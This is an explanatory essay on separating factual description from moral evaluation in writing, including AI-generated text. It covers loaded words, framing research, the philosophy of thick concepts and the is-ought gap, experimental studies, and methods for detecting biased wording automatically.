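# Separating factual description from moral evaluation in what AI systems write

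## How can a text judge while it seems only to describe?

A descriptive claim, such as "the bridge is 40 metres long", states how things are, and evidence can show whether it is true without settling whether those things are good or bad. An evaluative claim states that something is good, bad, right, wrong, admirable or blameworthy. Evaluation is moral when it concerns how people ought to act or what they deserve praise or blame for, as in "the mayor was wrong to close the bridge". Readers expect news reports, encyclopedia entries and summaries to mostly describe, and many now expect the same of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

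Description and evaluation often occur in the same phrase. The LibreTexts textbook page *Deceiving with Loaded Language* gives the example of calling La Toya Jackson a great singer, which describes her as a singer and evaluates her singing. Calling her short and well paid only describes her. A reader who dislikes short people may think less of her, but that evaluation is the reader's, so a reader's reaction alone cannot prove that the writer judged anything. With some words, such as "cruel", the description and the evaluation are hard to separate. Philosophers call these thick terms, and Vayrynen's *Thick Ethical Concepts* (2016) surveys the dispute over how the two parts are related.

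A writer can also pass judgement without writing an openly evaluative sentence. One way is to use a loaded word, which both describes something and conveys approval or disapproval of it, when a less charged word exists. LibreTexts cites an American news story in which "the Russian Bear kicked up a fuss" over a US bombing of Libya. The reporter could have written that the Russians strongly objected. Another way is selective emphasis through the choice, order and omission of facts, each of which may be true and neutrally worded. The last is an implied verdict, a judgement that the reader draws though no sentence states it.

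Media scholars study this as framing. Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993) gives the most cited definition. To frame a matter is to select parts of it and make them more salient (easier to notice, understand or remember) so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a "moral evaluation" or a remedy. A frame need not do all four. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news, which presented certain civil wars as problems, communist rebels as their cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong and US support for the other side as the remedy. Entman adds that what a frame omits may guide an audience as much as what it includes, and that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still pass on a dominant frame.

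*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) compares the openings of three news reports about a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News reported that US forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis while fending off ambushes. The New York Times wrote of "as many as 54 insurgents" and added that Iraqis disputed the toll. Al Jazeera's English site wrote that commanders "admitted they had no proof", and that the only bodies at the hospital were those of civilians, including a child. The paper attributes the differences to omission, word choice and how much credibility each outlet gave the army as a source. The word "admitted" contributes to the last of these, since it presents a remark about evidence as a concession. But real reports like these differ in many ways at once, so nobody can tell from them what effect each difference had.

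### One event, five reports

The event below is invented, and so are all five reports of it.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | Police removed 60 tents from a park where about 80 people lived. The city offered 35 shelter beds. Neighbours had filed 140 complaints. The temperature that night was below freezing. |
| Loaded | Police tore down 60 tents in a park where about 80 people lived. The city offered 35 shelter beds. Neighbours had filed 140 complaints. The temperature that night was below freezing. |
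| Cold night | The temperature was below freezing on the night police removed 60 tents from a park. About 80 people lived there. The city offered 35 shelter beds. |
| Complaints | Neighbours had filed 140 complaints about tents in a park. Police removed the tents. The city offered 35 shelter beds. |
| Implied verdict | Police removed 60 tents from a park where about 80 people lived. The city managed to offer only 35 beds. |

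The loaded version differs from the plain one only in the verb and its preposition. Researchers call two texts that differ in only one respect a minimal pair, and use such pairs to isolate the effect of that difference. "Tore down" suggests roughness and disregard. It may also imply a factual claim, that officers ripped or broke the tents, and if they did, the phrase is partly an accurate description. A writer on the other side could have chosen "cleaned up", which likens the tents to dirt.

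The cold-night version omits the complaints. It gives the temperature first and puts the 80 residents next to the 35 beds, so a reader can work out that 45 people had no bed on offer. The complaints version omits the temperature and the number of residents, and without that number 35 beds may look like enough. Rewording would not fix either text, because the words are already plain. A human or AI editor could not find the slant without knowing the missing facts. The plain version is also selective, since it leaves out how long the camp had stood and whether anyone accepted a bed.

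Removing "only" and "managed to" from the last version would leave every fact in place but make the criticism of the city much weaker. "Only" implies that the city should have reached a number higher than 35, and "managed to" suggests that even reaching 35 took effort.

Philosophers of language study how a sentence can convey something without stating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes a presupposition as information that a speaker marks as taken for granted. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" takes for granted that China used to stockpile them, and such an assumption typically survives when the sentence becomes a question or a denial. A conversational implicature is easier to take back. "The knave stole most of the tarts" suggests that he left some, but the speaker can add without contradiction that he stole them all.

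A text can convey a judgement in either way. "When will the city stop neglecting the people in the park?" presupposes neglect, and anyone who answers with a date has accepted the charge. The verdict in the table is more like an implicature, because the criticism would fade if the reporter added that the county had only 35 free beds. A writer can therefore easily disown an implied verdict, and two careful readers may disagree about whether it is there.

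### Falsehood, doubt and feeling

A false statement such as "police removed 600 tents" may contain no evaluation, and a text can be slanted even when it is accurate, like the cold-night report. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025), a study of news summaries written by language models, gives a real example. The human-written summary reported a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. The model's summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both summaries can fit the facts, so a check for accuracy alone could pass both.

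Expressing uncertainty is also separate from judging. "Police may have removed about 60 tents" contains a hedge but no judgement, "the removal was wrong" contains a judgement but no hedge, and "the removal was arguably wrong" contains both. Hedges also affect readers, but in a different way. In *The Psychology of Framing*, a review of research on how wording shapes thought, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) report that people form worse impressions of speakers who hedge and find them less persuasive.

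Emotional tone is also distinct from evaluation. "A woman cried as she packed her blankets" reports a feeling and blames nobody, while "the removal breached the city's duty to its residents" makes a moral evaluation in a cool tone. The distinction is less clear for single words. Flusberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Hauser and Schwarz in which people read that a man came home "a totally changed man" or "an utterly changed man". Neither adverb evaluates him, but "utterly" tends to appear alongside negative words, and people who read it rated him as colder and less competent.

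### How far wording moves readers

Flusberg and colleagues sort framing techniques by what the writer changes. Lexical framing changes the label, as "tore down" does. Grammatical framing changes the form of the sentence, so that "60 tents came down" omits the agent named in "police removed 60 tents." Equivalency framing presents one fact in logically equivalent forms, such as beds for 35 of 80 people or no beds for 45 of them. The reviewers also include the order of items in a list in this category. Figurative framing relies mostly on metaphor, such as a "sweep" of the camp. Psychological-distance framing shifts between the abstract and the concrete, such as from shelter statistics to the story of one resident. The reviewers warn that these categories overlap.

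Several experiments bear directly on moral judgement. Fausey and Boroditsky found that people reading about an accidental fire assigned more blame and financial liability to a woman when they read that she had toppled the candle than when they read that "the candle toppled". Rucker and colleagues asked Americans how warmly they felt towards people living in the country without authorisation, and varied only the label. "Illegal aliens", "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented aliens" all drew colder ratings than "undocumented immigrants" or "noncitizens".

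Emphasis has similar effects. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley gave students a news story about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally, headlined either as a test of free speech or as a safety concern. Students who read the free-speech version were more tolerant of the rally. Their answers suggested that this was because the story had changed how much weight they gave to free speech and public order, two values they already held.

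One meta-analysis of moral reasoning found that framing in positive or negative terms produced an average difference of half a standard deviation between groups, which fell to 0.22 after correction for publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect). Effects of metaphor are smaller still. In Loftus and Palmer's famous 1974 experiment, people who had watched films of car crashes estimated a speed of 40.8 miles per hour when the question used "smashed" and 31.8 when it used "contacted", but attempts to replicate it have given inconsistent results. Strong prior views can also cancel an effect. In a study that described crime as a "beast" or a "virus", the metaphor changed which remedies Democrats and independents favoured but did not affect Republicans. Violent metaphors in one anti-immigration text backfired and made readers more favourable to immigration.

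Wording does shift judgement, though usually modestly. Any single striking experiment deserves some suspicion, and most of the evidence comes from English speakers in rich Western countries. Flusberg and colleagues argue that such shifts don't show readers to be irrational, because a choice of words carries information. On their account, a reader of "tore down" may sensibly infer that the writer saw or heard of rough handling. The reliability of that inference depends on the writer's reasons for choosing the phrase.

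### How a language model could pick up the habit

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large collection of human writing. The model learns from how people use loaded words in that writing. If writers tend to call some governments "regimes" and others "administrations", a model that predicts well will do the same, without anyone intending it.

Developers then train the model further on sample answers and human ratings. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. If raters favour answers that express sympathy or condemn wrongdoing, the model will learn to add such remarks, perhaps even where the user wanted only the facts. Raters who preferred dry answers would train it to leave them out. This is a reason to look for evaluative habits in models, but their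 size and direction have to be measured.

### Macro F1 and Cohen's kappa

Measuring this mostly means labeling sentences and comparing the labels with someone else's. Suppose experts label 20 of 100 sentences as evaluative and the other 80 as descriptive, and a program then labels the same sentences.

| | Experts: evaluative | Experts: descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Program: evaluative | 10 | 5 |
| Program: descriptive | 10 | 75 |

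The program agrees with the experts on 85 of the 100 sentences but misses half of the evaluative ones. The F1 score reflects these misses. For the evaluative class, precision is the share of the program's "evaluative" labels that are right (10 of 15, or 0.67), and recall is the share of evaluative sentences that it found (10 of 20, or 0.50). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.57 here. The same formula gives 0.91 for the descriptive class. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.74, so it counts the rare class as heavily as the common one. A program that called every sentence descriptive would be right on 80 of the 100 sentences but would have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

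Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose the same table now compares two people, one of whom calls 15 of 100 sentences evaluative and the other 20. If each had assigned those labels at random, they would be expected to agree on "evaluative" for 3% of sentences (0.15 × 0.20) and on "descriptive" for 68% (0.85 × 0.80), or 71% in all. They actually agreed on 85%. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (85 − 71) ÷ (100 − 71), or 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A high kappa does not show that either labeller is right, since two people with the same blind spot will also agree very well.

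Pastorino and Moosavi used a jury of three language models to label summaries as framed or not framed. On 320 summaries, the jury's majority vote matched expert labels with a kappa of 0.616, which is substantial agreement on a widely used scale. But experts agreed with only 77.8% of the jury's "framed" labels, and they found framing in 16.3% of the summaries the jury had labelled not framed. Pastorino and Moosavi therefore corrected the jury's counts for both kinds of error before comparing summarisation systems.

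## Can description and evaluation be fully separated?

Anyone who tries to remove the evaluation from a text assumes that the description can be kept without it. Philosophers have debated that assumption since the eighteenth century, first in relation to whole arguments and later in relation to single words.

### What Hume denied

The dispute usually starts from one paragraph by David Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume complains that writers on morality begin by stating what is the case, about God or human affairs, then suddenly put an "ought" or an "ought not" in every sentence. Because an "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", he argues, these writers must explain how it can be deduced from statements entirely different from it, which seems to him "altogether inconceivable". The resulting thesis,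 called Hume's Law or the is-ought gap, is that no set of purely non-evaluative premises entails an evaluative conclusion. For example, "the dam will flood 40 farms" does not entail "nobody ought to build the dam". That conclusion needs a further evaluative premise, such as "nobody ought to flood farms for the sake of electricity".

Hume's claim that "ought" cannot be deduced from "is" could mean that logic alone never leads from one to the other, or that logic plus definitions never does. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), illustrates the difference with two inferences. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" has the same logical form as "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers", so it is valid only once we add the definition of a bachelor. Pigden argues that Hume meant the narrower claim, about logic alone, because Hume treated the point as too obvious to need an argument,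 and his readers had learned that a valid conclusion contains nothing absent from the premises. Hume also defined virtue, as whatever quality gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", which he would not have done if he had thought moral words indefinable.

The logician Arthur Prior pointed out that even the narrow claim is not strictly correct. From "the dam is 40 metres high" it follows that either the dam is 40 metres high or nobody ought to build it. This conclusion contains an "ought", but the inference would still hold whatever words replaced the "ought". Pigden therefore claims only that no "ought" follows from an "is" by logic alone unless it could be replaced in this way.

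Hume's Law concerns which statements follow from which, not whether every word is either descriptive or evaluative. It could hold even in a language where half the adjectives described and evaluated at once, because sentences with those adjectives would count as evaluative and couldn't be derived from purely descriptive premises. Hume makes a bolder claim just before his paragraph on "is" and "ought". He writes that if you examine a wilful murder "in all lights", you will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no vice until you look inside yourself and find a feeling of disapproval. This claim is about where the wrongness of the act comes from, and it leaves open whether the word "murder" has a descriptive part that a writer could use without the evaluation.

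In 1958 Philippa Foot used a thick term to attack the gap between description and evaluation. She held that nobody who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect can consistently deny that it is rude. She took the first claim to be plain description, and calling a remark rude condemns it, so a condemnation would follow from a description. Vayrynen gives a common reply, modelled on one by R. M. Hare, which runs the same argument with a word that many people object to. An act is an overt sexual display, so it is lewd, so it is bad in a certain way. Someone who sees nothing wrong with sexual display can accept the premise and reject the conclusion without contradiction, so one of the steps must fail. Foot already had an answer for people who reject the first step. Refusing to call a dried plum a prune doesn't make it any less of a prune, and perhaps an overt sexual display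 is lewd whatever the speaker feels about the word. But then the step from "lewd" to "bad" has to fail, so much depends on how firmly the condemnation is attached to the word.

### "Cruel" as a description plus an attitude

Separabilists hold that a thick term has two components, a non-evaluative description and an evaluation, which we can at least in principle separate. The idea goes back to Charles Stevenson, who pointed out in 1938 that a speaker can change what a word like "culture" describes while keeping the praise that comes with it. In 1952 Hare made a related distinction between words that are primarily evaluative, such as "good", and words that are evaluative only secondarily. For Stevenson and Hare, the evaluative component was an attitude or a prescription, and so neither true nor false. Other separabilists treat it as an ordinary belief that the thing is bad.

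On the simplest version, "cruel" means something like "knowingly causes suffering" plus disapproval. This explains how two people can agree on everything a jailer did and still disagree about whether to condemn it. It also explains how we can criticize a word. Simon Blackburn's example is "cute" as applied to adult women, where he says an infantile and unthreatening manner attracts admiration. He argues that we must be able to separate the manner from the admiration in order to object that the manner doesn't deserve it.

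It is hard to define "cruel" without making a value judgement. "Knowingly causes suffering" wrongly includes a nurse who vaccinates a frightened child. Adding "needlessly" excludes the nurse, but only if we judge that health is worth a moment's pain. Adding "for pleasure" instead excludes the nurse without that judgement, but it also excludes a jailer who leaves prisoners thirsty because fetching water is a bother. "For pleasure or out of indifference" includes the jailer, but also a competent surgeon who does not care how patients feel. Other definitions are possible, but each of these either misclassifies someone or relies on a value judgement.

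In a passage that Mises Wire quotes, Hilary Putnam argues that attempts to split thick concepts into descriptive and evaluative parts fail because nobody can say what the descriptive meaning of "cruel" is without using "cruel" or a synonym. This argument is weak on its own. People can rarely define words that they use correctly, and a missing definition may show only that English lacks the vocabulary.

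### The disentangling objection

John McDowell gave a stronger argument in 1981, and Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985, argued similarly. Vayrynen reconstructs the argument in three steps, applied here to "cruel".

1. If "cruel" consists of a neutral description that covers exactly the cruel acts, plus a negative evaluation, then someone could learn to pick out the cruel acts without understanding what is supposed to be bad about them.
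2. Nobody could do that.
3. So "cruel" does not consist of such a description plus an evaluation.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Suppose an outsider who has no grasp of why anyone minds cruelty is given a list of cruel acts: kicking a dog, mimicking a boy's stammer, telling a widow that her husband never loved her. These acts have almost nothing physical in common. To learn the word "cruel" in the sense McDowell needs, the outsider must judge new cases correctly and notice their own mistakes. The new cases might include a father who refuses to speak to his daughter for a week, or a coach who makes an exhausted team run another lap. Insiders judge them by seeing whether the new act is bad in the way the earlier ones were, which the outsider cannot do.

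Cruel acts might still share a neutral pattern that nobody has noticed, just as all samples of water turned out to share a chemical structure. An outsider might then learn the pattern from enough examples. To rule this out, McDowell's supporters need a further thesis, which philosophers call shapelessness. Shapelessness is the view that no neutral similarity, even an undiscovered one, unites the things an evaluative word applies to. This is plausible for "cruel", but our failure to find a pattern so far is only modest evidence for it.

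Separabilists can reply more directly by denying the first step. "Cruel" could have a descriptive and an evaluative component even if the descriptive one doesn't cover exactly the acts that are cruel. Stephan Burton proposed that a thick term means "bad in virtue of some particular instance of" a general description. On this analysis, a selfish act is bad because of some particular way the agent put herself first. Many acts put the agent first without being selfish, so an outsider who knew only the description would misapply the word, as McDowell says.

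Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka go further and put a second evaluation inside the description. In their sketch, an act is courageous if it is good and the agent accepts harm or risk for the sake of goods greater than the evil of that harm, where having this feature makes any act good. To apply the word, one has to know which goals are good, and one can't learn that from a neutral description. A similar sketch of "cruel" might be "bad because it causes suffering that no sufficient good requires". Brent Kyle analyzes thick concepts as expansions of thin ones, so that "kind" means roughly "good to someone as an end". Vayrynen notes that Kyle's rough gloss of "courageous", "true to a good cause despite risk", also fits many reckless acts.

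These replies work, I think most readers would agree, as a defence of two components.

 

If Elstein and Hurka are right, "courageous" can be separated into parts, but "good" appears twice among them, and deleting it leaves a description that fits too many acts. So an editor may be able to separate the parts of a concept and still have no neutral phrase for the same cases.

Inseparabilists, including Williams and Putnam, conclude that a thick concept cannot be separated into description and evaluation. McDowell's argument does not establish this conclusion, since a separabilist can accept its second step. Inseparabilists must also explain what "cruel" and "bad" have in common if neither contains the other. Jonathan Dancy suggests that cruelty and badness both matter to what we should do without needing further explanation, whereas water matters only if, say, someone is thirsty. Philosophers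 who think all reasons for action depend on the agent's own motives reject that contrast.

### Is the condemnation part of the meaning?

Both camps mostly assume that calling something "cruel" condemns it because of what the word means. Väyrynen rejected this in a 2013 book, *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty*, arguing that general norms of conversation better explain the link between thick words and evaluation. People who call things cruel nearly always disapprove of them, and everyone knows it, so hearers take the disapproval for granted. The disapproval normally stays in the background, and the speaker's main point is that the act was cruel.

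The best evidence that a word can carry praise without stating it comes from words tied to values some speakers reject. People who see no merit in sexual restraint avoid saying "Isolde is chaste". They also avoid "Isolde isn't chaste", "Is Isolde chaste?" and "If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan", none of which states that she is. The praise persists in these sentences, as background assumptions tend to do. If it were part of what "chaste" states, it should disappear along with the claim about Isolde.

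Speakers can also set the evaluation aside in some contexts. Vayrynen cites Matti Eklund's example of someone who enjoyed a carnival but found that it "just wasn't lewd", and hopes that it will be next year. That speaker uses "lewd" without disapproval. In *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?*, Kyle defends the semantic view, on which the evaluation is part of the word's meaning, by arguing that many thick concepts, and perhaps all, entail evaluations. On his account, people who reject the values behind "chaste" should conclude that nothing is chaste, and even asking whether Isolde is chaste would suggest that she might be. He needs a separate explanation for the negated sentence, which makes his account more complicated than Vayrynen's but hardly refutes it.

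### "Cruel, but not bad in any way"

A more direct test is to use the word and then try to take back the evaluation. A speaker who says she ate "some" of the cookies can add that she ate them all without contradicting herself, but a speaker who calls Tom a bachelor cannot add that he is married. "That was cruel, and not bad in any way" sounds to most philosophers more like the bachelor case.

Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, tested this question with ordinary speakers. They recruited 868 people online, explained what a contradiction is, and analysed the answers of the 779 who got at least one of two test questions right. Each participant read one type of statement. In the thick-term conditions, a speaker described Amy, or something Amy did, with a word such as "rude" or "friendly", then denied saying anything negative or positive by it. Participants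 rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). The study used six negative and six positive words, and three comparison groups.

| What the speaker takes back | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Part of a word's meaning (a couch that is not furniture) | 7.33 |
| Evaluation in a negative thick term, of behaviour | 7.29 |
| Evaluation in a negative thick term, of character | 7.21 |
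| Evaluation in a positive thick term, of character | 6.22 |
| Evaluation in a positive thick term, of behaviour | 5.98 |
| A suggestion that holds in most contexts ("some" for "not all") | 3.04 |
| A suggestion that depends on the context | 2.70 |

When pooled, the thick terms scored about 0.6 or 0.7 points below the meaning cases and 3.6 to 4.0 points above the mere suggestions. Willemsen and Reuter conclude that the results favour the semantic view but do not fully fit it. Scores for individual words varied a good deal. "Cruel" scored 8.05 for behaviour, almost the same as the couch at 8.07, while "honest" scored 5.12.

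Vayrynen accepts the ratings but disputes the conclusion. His theory never implied that a speaker could cancel the evaluation so bluntly. It needs the indirect kind of suspension found in the carnival example, which the experiment did not test. Willemsen and Reuter also left out words tied to religion and sexual morality, because people disagree about the values behind them, but most of Vayrynen's evidence comes from those words. So the experiment is strong evidence against the idea that "cruel" merely hints at badness, as "some" hints at "not all", but rather weak evidence against Vayrynen's theory.

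Willemsen and Reuter had predicted the gap between negative and positive words before running the experiment, but none of the existing philosophical accounts of thick terms had. A speaker who says "honest, but I don't mean that positively" might mean "too honest", which would replace praise with blame. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* with 700 native English speakers, who each judged one statement. This time the speaker denied saying anything positive or negative and added, "I mean this in a fully neutral way". Positive thick terms averaged 4.90. Few people chose the middle of the scale, and the most common answers were 1 and 9. Thick terms of both kinds averaged 5.61, so the negative ones averaged about 6.3.

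Willemsen and colleagues explain the split by what people expect of each other. We expect ordinary honesty, so "she was honest" may report only that she met the standard, without praising her, but nobody is expected to meet a minimum standard of cruelty. In a second study, 340 participants rated behaviour described in negative terms an average of 1.66 points away from "exactly what I expect", compared with 0.91 for positive terms. In a third study, participants read short stories in which someone either met or exceeded expectations. They took the same positive word as less positive, and as giving little or no praise, when the person had only met expectations.

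The 2024 data also show a limit of the method. "Good", "great" and "ideal" averaged only 5.57, although "good" is clearly evaluative, so a middling score cannot show that an evaluation lies outside a word's meaning. High scores are also open to doubt. Willemsen and Reuter suggest that people may refuse to let a speaker take back an insult because insults do harm. If so, the rating for "rude" partly measures disapproval of the speaker. The practical finding for editors is firmer than the theoretical one. Adding "I mean this neutrally" to "cruel" will not convince most readers, while adding it to "honest" will convince about half.

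### "Artist" and other words with two standards

Some nouns combine description and evaluation in a different way. A woman who makes sculptures for a living is an artist by one standard, but by another she is an artist only if her work lives up to what an artist should be or do. Philosophers call these dual-character concepts, and a person can meet either standard without meeting the other. "She sells paintings, but she's no artist" therefore makes sense. "Cruel" doesn't have separate descriptive and evaluative standards, which is why "cruel, but not bad" sounds odd. Vayrynen mentions a rival analysis on which "artist" simply has two related meanings.

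On either analysis, "he is no scientist" could be a claim about someone's job, which a payroll record would settle, or a judgment about his respect for evidence. An editor has to work out which is meant before changing the sentence, because "he has never held a research post" would be a fair rewording only if the sentence is about his job.

### What the theories imply for rewriting

Theories of words like "cruel" differ on what a neutral rewrite of "The foreman was cruel to the apprentices" would lose. On the simplest separabilist view, a neutral synonym for "cruel" must be possible, even if we have to coin it, and using it would lose only the writer's disapproval. This is the only view of the four here that guarantees a one-word substitute, and McDowell's argument damages it most. On Elstein and Hurka's view, a rewriter can say that the foreman made the apprentices suffer, but loses the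 information that nothing good enough required it. On the inseparabilist view, no neutral phrase can give the same description. Vayrynen places the evaluation outside the word's meaning, but he too says that neutral paraphrases of thick terms are rarely available, partly because what counts as rude or generous shifts with context.

McDowell's argument concerns a rule for every cruel act, past and future, which someone writing about one foreman doesn't need. "The foreman locked two apprentices in an unheated shed overnight for arriving late" contains no thick term and gives the reader more information than "cruel" did. The argument does rule out a fixed list of replacements, one neutral phrase per thick word, that an editor could apply without looking at the case.

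However, the writer can give the longer description only if they know about the shed. If the source says only that the foreman was cruel, a rewriter can write that he "made the apprentices suffer", or attribute the word "cruel" to whoever used it, but cannot supply details without inventing them. Vayrynen's evidence about "chaste" also suggests that denying a thick word or turning it into a question may leave the evaluation in place.

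Words then fall into three rough groups.

| Group | Examples | What a rewriter can do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral substitute exists | "bureaucrat", "regime", "admitted" | Write "official", "government", "said" | Usually only the writer's attitude |
| Longer description needed | "cruel", "courageous", "rude" | Report what the person did, to whom and why | The general classification, and sometimes facts the source lacks |
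| Disputed | "honest", "chaste", "murder", "artist" | Work out the sense in context first | Depends on the sense |

A simple check for the first group is whether one version could be true and the other false. Every bureaucrat is an official, and calling a bureaucrat an official omits nothing that a record could confirm. "Regime" fits slightly less well, since some writers use it specifically for authoritarian governments, and replacing their "regime" with "government" loses that fact. Words with merely pleasant or unpleasant associations belong in none of the groups. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, class "sunny" as value-associated and separate it from evaluative adjectives such as "courageous". Their results suggest that "truly" and "really" often bring out the evaluative side of an adjective.

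"Honest", "chaste" and "murder" are disputed for different reasons. Speakers disagree about whether "honest" is a term of praise. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who rejects the values associated with "chaste" should say that the word is false of everyone, or that it is true of some people but misleading. What "murder" conveys depends on the setting. In "the court convicted her of murder", it reports a legal finding about intent and unlawfulness. An opponent of capital punishment who calls a lawful execution murder is condemning it. A program that replaced "murder" with "killing" everywhere would remove that condemnation, but it would also remove the legal finding from the court report.

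### Choosing the facts

A rewriter who replaces every loaded and thick word with particulars still has to choose which particulars to include. The sentence about the foreman mentions the cold and the lateness but not the colour of the shed, and a writer with no idea why people object to cruelty would not have known which of these to include. Selecting the facts therefore still requires the evaluative understanding that McDowell's outsider lacked. The selection can also be unfair, as in the two plainly worded park reports that each left out what the other side would have mentioned.

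A writer can select facts by relevance without taking sides, by including whatever would matter to either the foreman's critics or his defenders, such as an order from the factory owner, and leaving the verdict to readers. That policy also rests on the value judgment that readers should be able to decide for themselves.

Putnam held that values even help determine what we count as fact. First Things' *Fact/Value Dichotomy* summarises his argument that we can tell we have arrived at the truth only by relying on "epistemic values" such as coherence and simplicity. If so, no factual report is entirely value-free. But a preference for simple explanations is a different kind of value from disapproval of cruelty. For example, an investigator who attributes a fire to one faulty heater rather than three separate faults, because that explanation is simpler, has not blamed anyone.

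## How well can software find loaded words and opinionated sentences?

A newspaper archive, or everything a chatbot writes in a day, is too much text for people to check word by word, so since the 1990s researchers have written programs to do part of the work. The oldest form of the task is subjectivity detection, which means separating objective sentences from those that express an opinion, feeling or judgement. Later programs also look for the particular words that make a sentence subjective.

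### Word lists

The simplest method is to take a list of words that often express opinions, such as "terrible", "brilliant" and "dangerous", count how often they appear in a text, and divide by the text's length. *Mind Your POV* (2018), a study of what happens to Wikipedia articles after someone tags them as biased, used nine such lists along with words that Wikipedia's style manual discourages. The researchers used the count as a stand-in for bias because they knew of no reliable system for detecting biased style in Wikipedia articles.

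Word lists are easy to use, and anyone can see why a program flagged a word. But counting listed words ignores context. "The dose was dangerous" may be a plain medical fact, "the camp was dangerous" gives the writer's opinion, and "the mayor called the camp dangerous" gives the mayor's, yet each counts as one listed word. A list may also miss a loaded use of "tore down" because the phrase is neutral in sentences such as "they tore down the old wallpaper".

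### What Wikipedia's editors take out

Wikipedia requires a neutral point of view, and when volunteers reword sentences that lack it, the site keeps the wording from before and after. In 2013 Marta Recasens, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Dan Jurafsky used these records to study which words editors treat as biased, and they distinguished two kinds of bias. Framing bias comes from one-sided words, a category that overlaps heavily with loaded words such as "regime". This is narrower than framing in Entman's sense, which includes the choice of facts. Epistemological bias comes from words that subtly raise or lower a claim's credibility. For example, readers will take a danger to be real if a reporter writes that the mayor "pointed out" the danger, but they may doubt it if the reporter writes that the mayor "claimed" there was one.

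The second kind is easy to overlook because the words are ordinary. Most people also wouldn't consider them loaded, since "pointed out" neither praises nor condemns the camp.

*A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023) notes that the 2013 method could only pick out a single word in a sentence already known to be biased. That would help an editor find the word that prompted a complaint about a sentence, but the method could not search a million sentences for the biased ones.

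### Verbs that take sides

In 2016 Hannah Rashkin, Sameer Singh and Yejin Choi proposed connotation frames, which record what the choice of a verb suggests about the people involved. In "the landlord robbed the tenants", the frame for "rob" indicates that the writer sides with the tenants, that the event harmed them and that they probably resented it. Swapping the landlord and the tenants reverses the blame, but a count of loaded words would be the same for both sentences. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a review of research on slanted news, lists connotation bias, framing bias and epistemological bias as forms of linguistic bias.

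A frame describes how people typically use a verb, so it can be wrong about a particular case. Cutting someone usually harms them, but a writer who says "the surgeon cut the patient" isn't accusing anyone.

### "Know", "believe" and "say"

Reporting verbs have been studied most closely in experiments. "Know" presupposes that what follows is true, while "believe" does not. Chuey, Luo and Markman (2023), in *Epistemic language in news headlines affects readers’ perceptions of objectivity*, tested whether the choice of verb also affects whether readers think the matter has a true answer. They wrote 15 headlines on topics few people have views about, such as "Tortoise breeders believe tortoises are becoming more popular pets", and either varied the verb or stated the claim without attributing it to anyone. Participants rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely the claim was to be true, and whether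 it was a matter of opinion or fact.

When the same people rated both truth and objectivity, claims with "know" and "understand" scored higher on both than claims with "believe" and "think". Chuey and colleagues then had separate groups give one rating each, in case the two questions had influenced each other. The verb no longer had a detectable effect on truth ratings, but its effect on objectivity ratings remained strong. Headlines with no reporting verb seemed the most factual. Two further studies used edited versions of real headlines about climate change, a topic on which people already have opinions, and "believe" again made the claims look more like opinion. *Is it a fact?* (2024), a later paper from the same group, gives an example in which readers saw methane levels as more a matter of opinion if scientists "believe" that emissions reached a record in 2021 than if they "know" it,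 although instruments measure methane.

These results complicate the standard advice to replace "admitted" or "claimed" with "said". *Corpus-based critical discourse analysis of reporting practices in English news reports* treats "say", "report" and "tell" as neutral because they don't show the journalist's attitude. In the climate headlines, though, both "say" and "understand" made claims look more objective than "believe" did. "Said" is still the best choice in most reports, and I would guess most editors agree, but it still affects how readers see a claim.

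### Classifiers trained on labelled sentences

From about 2018, most researchers stopped writing word lists and started fine-tuning. They took an existing language model, such as Google's BERT, and trained it further on sentences that people had labelled. The resulting classifier processes the whole sentence, so a word's effect on the result can depend on the words around it.

*Subjective Multi-Bias Detection with Large Language Models* (Li and Zhu, 2026) reports work from 2023 that applied this method to the two kinds of bias from the Wikipedia research. A fine-tuned BERT had an F1 of 0.49 for framing bias and 0.25 for epistemological bias. Separate classifiers built on Llama 2, a larger model from Meta, raised these to 0.75 and 0.52. Part of the remaining gap is due to the data containing fewer examples of epistemological bias, so the gap doesn't prove that epistemological bias, such as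 "pointed out", is inherently harder to detect than framing bias, such as "regime".

One of the classifier's errors involved a sentence about a school founded by parents "interested in providing a rigorous education for their children." Annotators had found framing bias in the sentence, but the classifier detected none. "Rigorous" would be praise if it described the school, but here it describes what the parents wanted, so it is hard to say the classifier was wrong.

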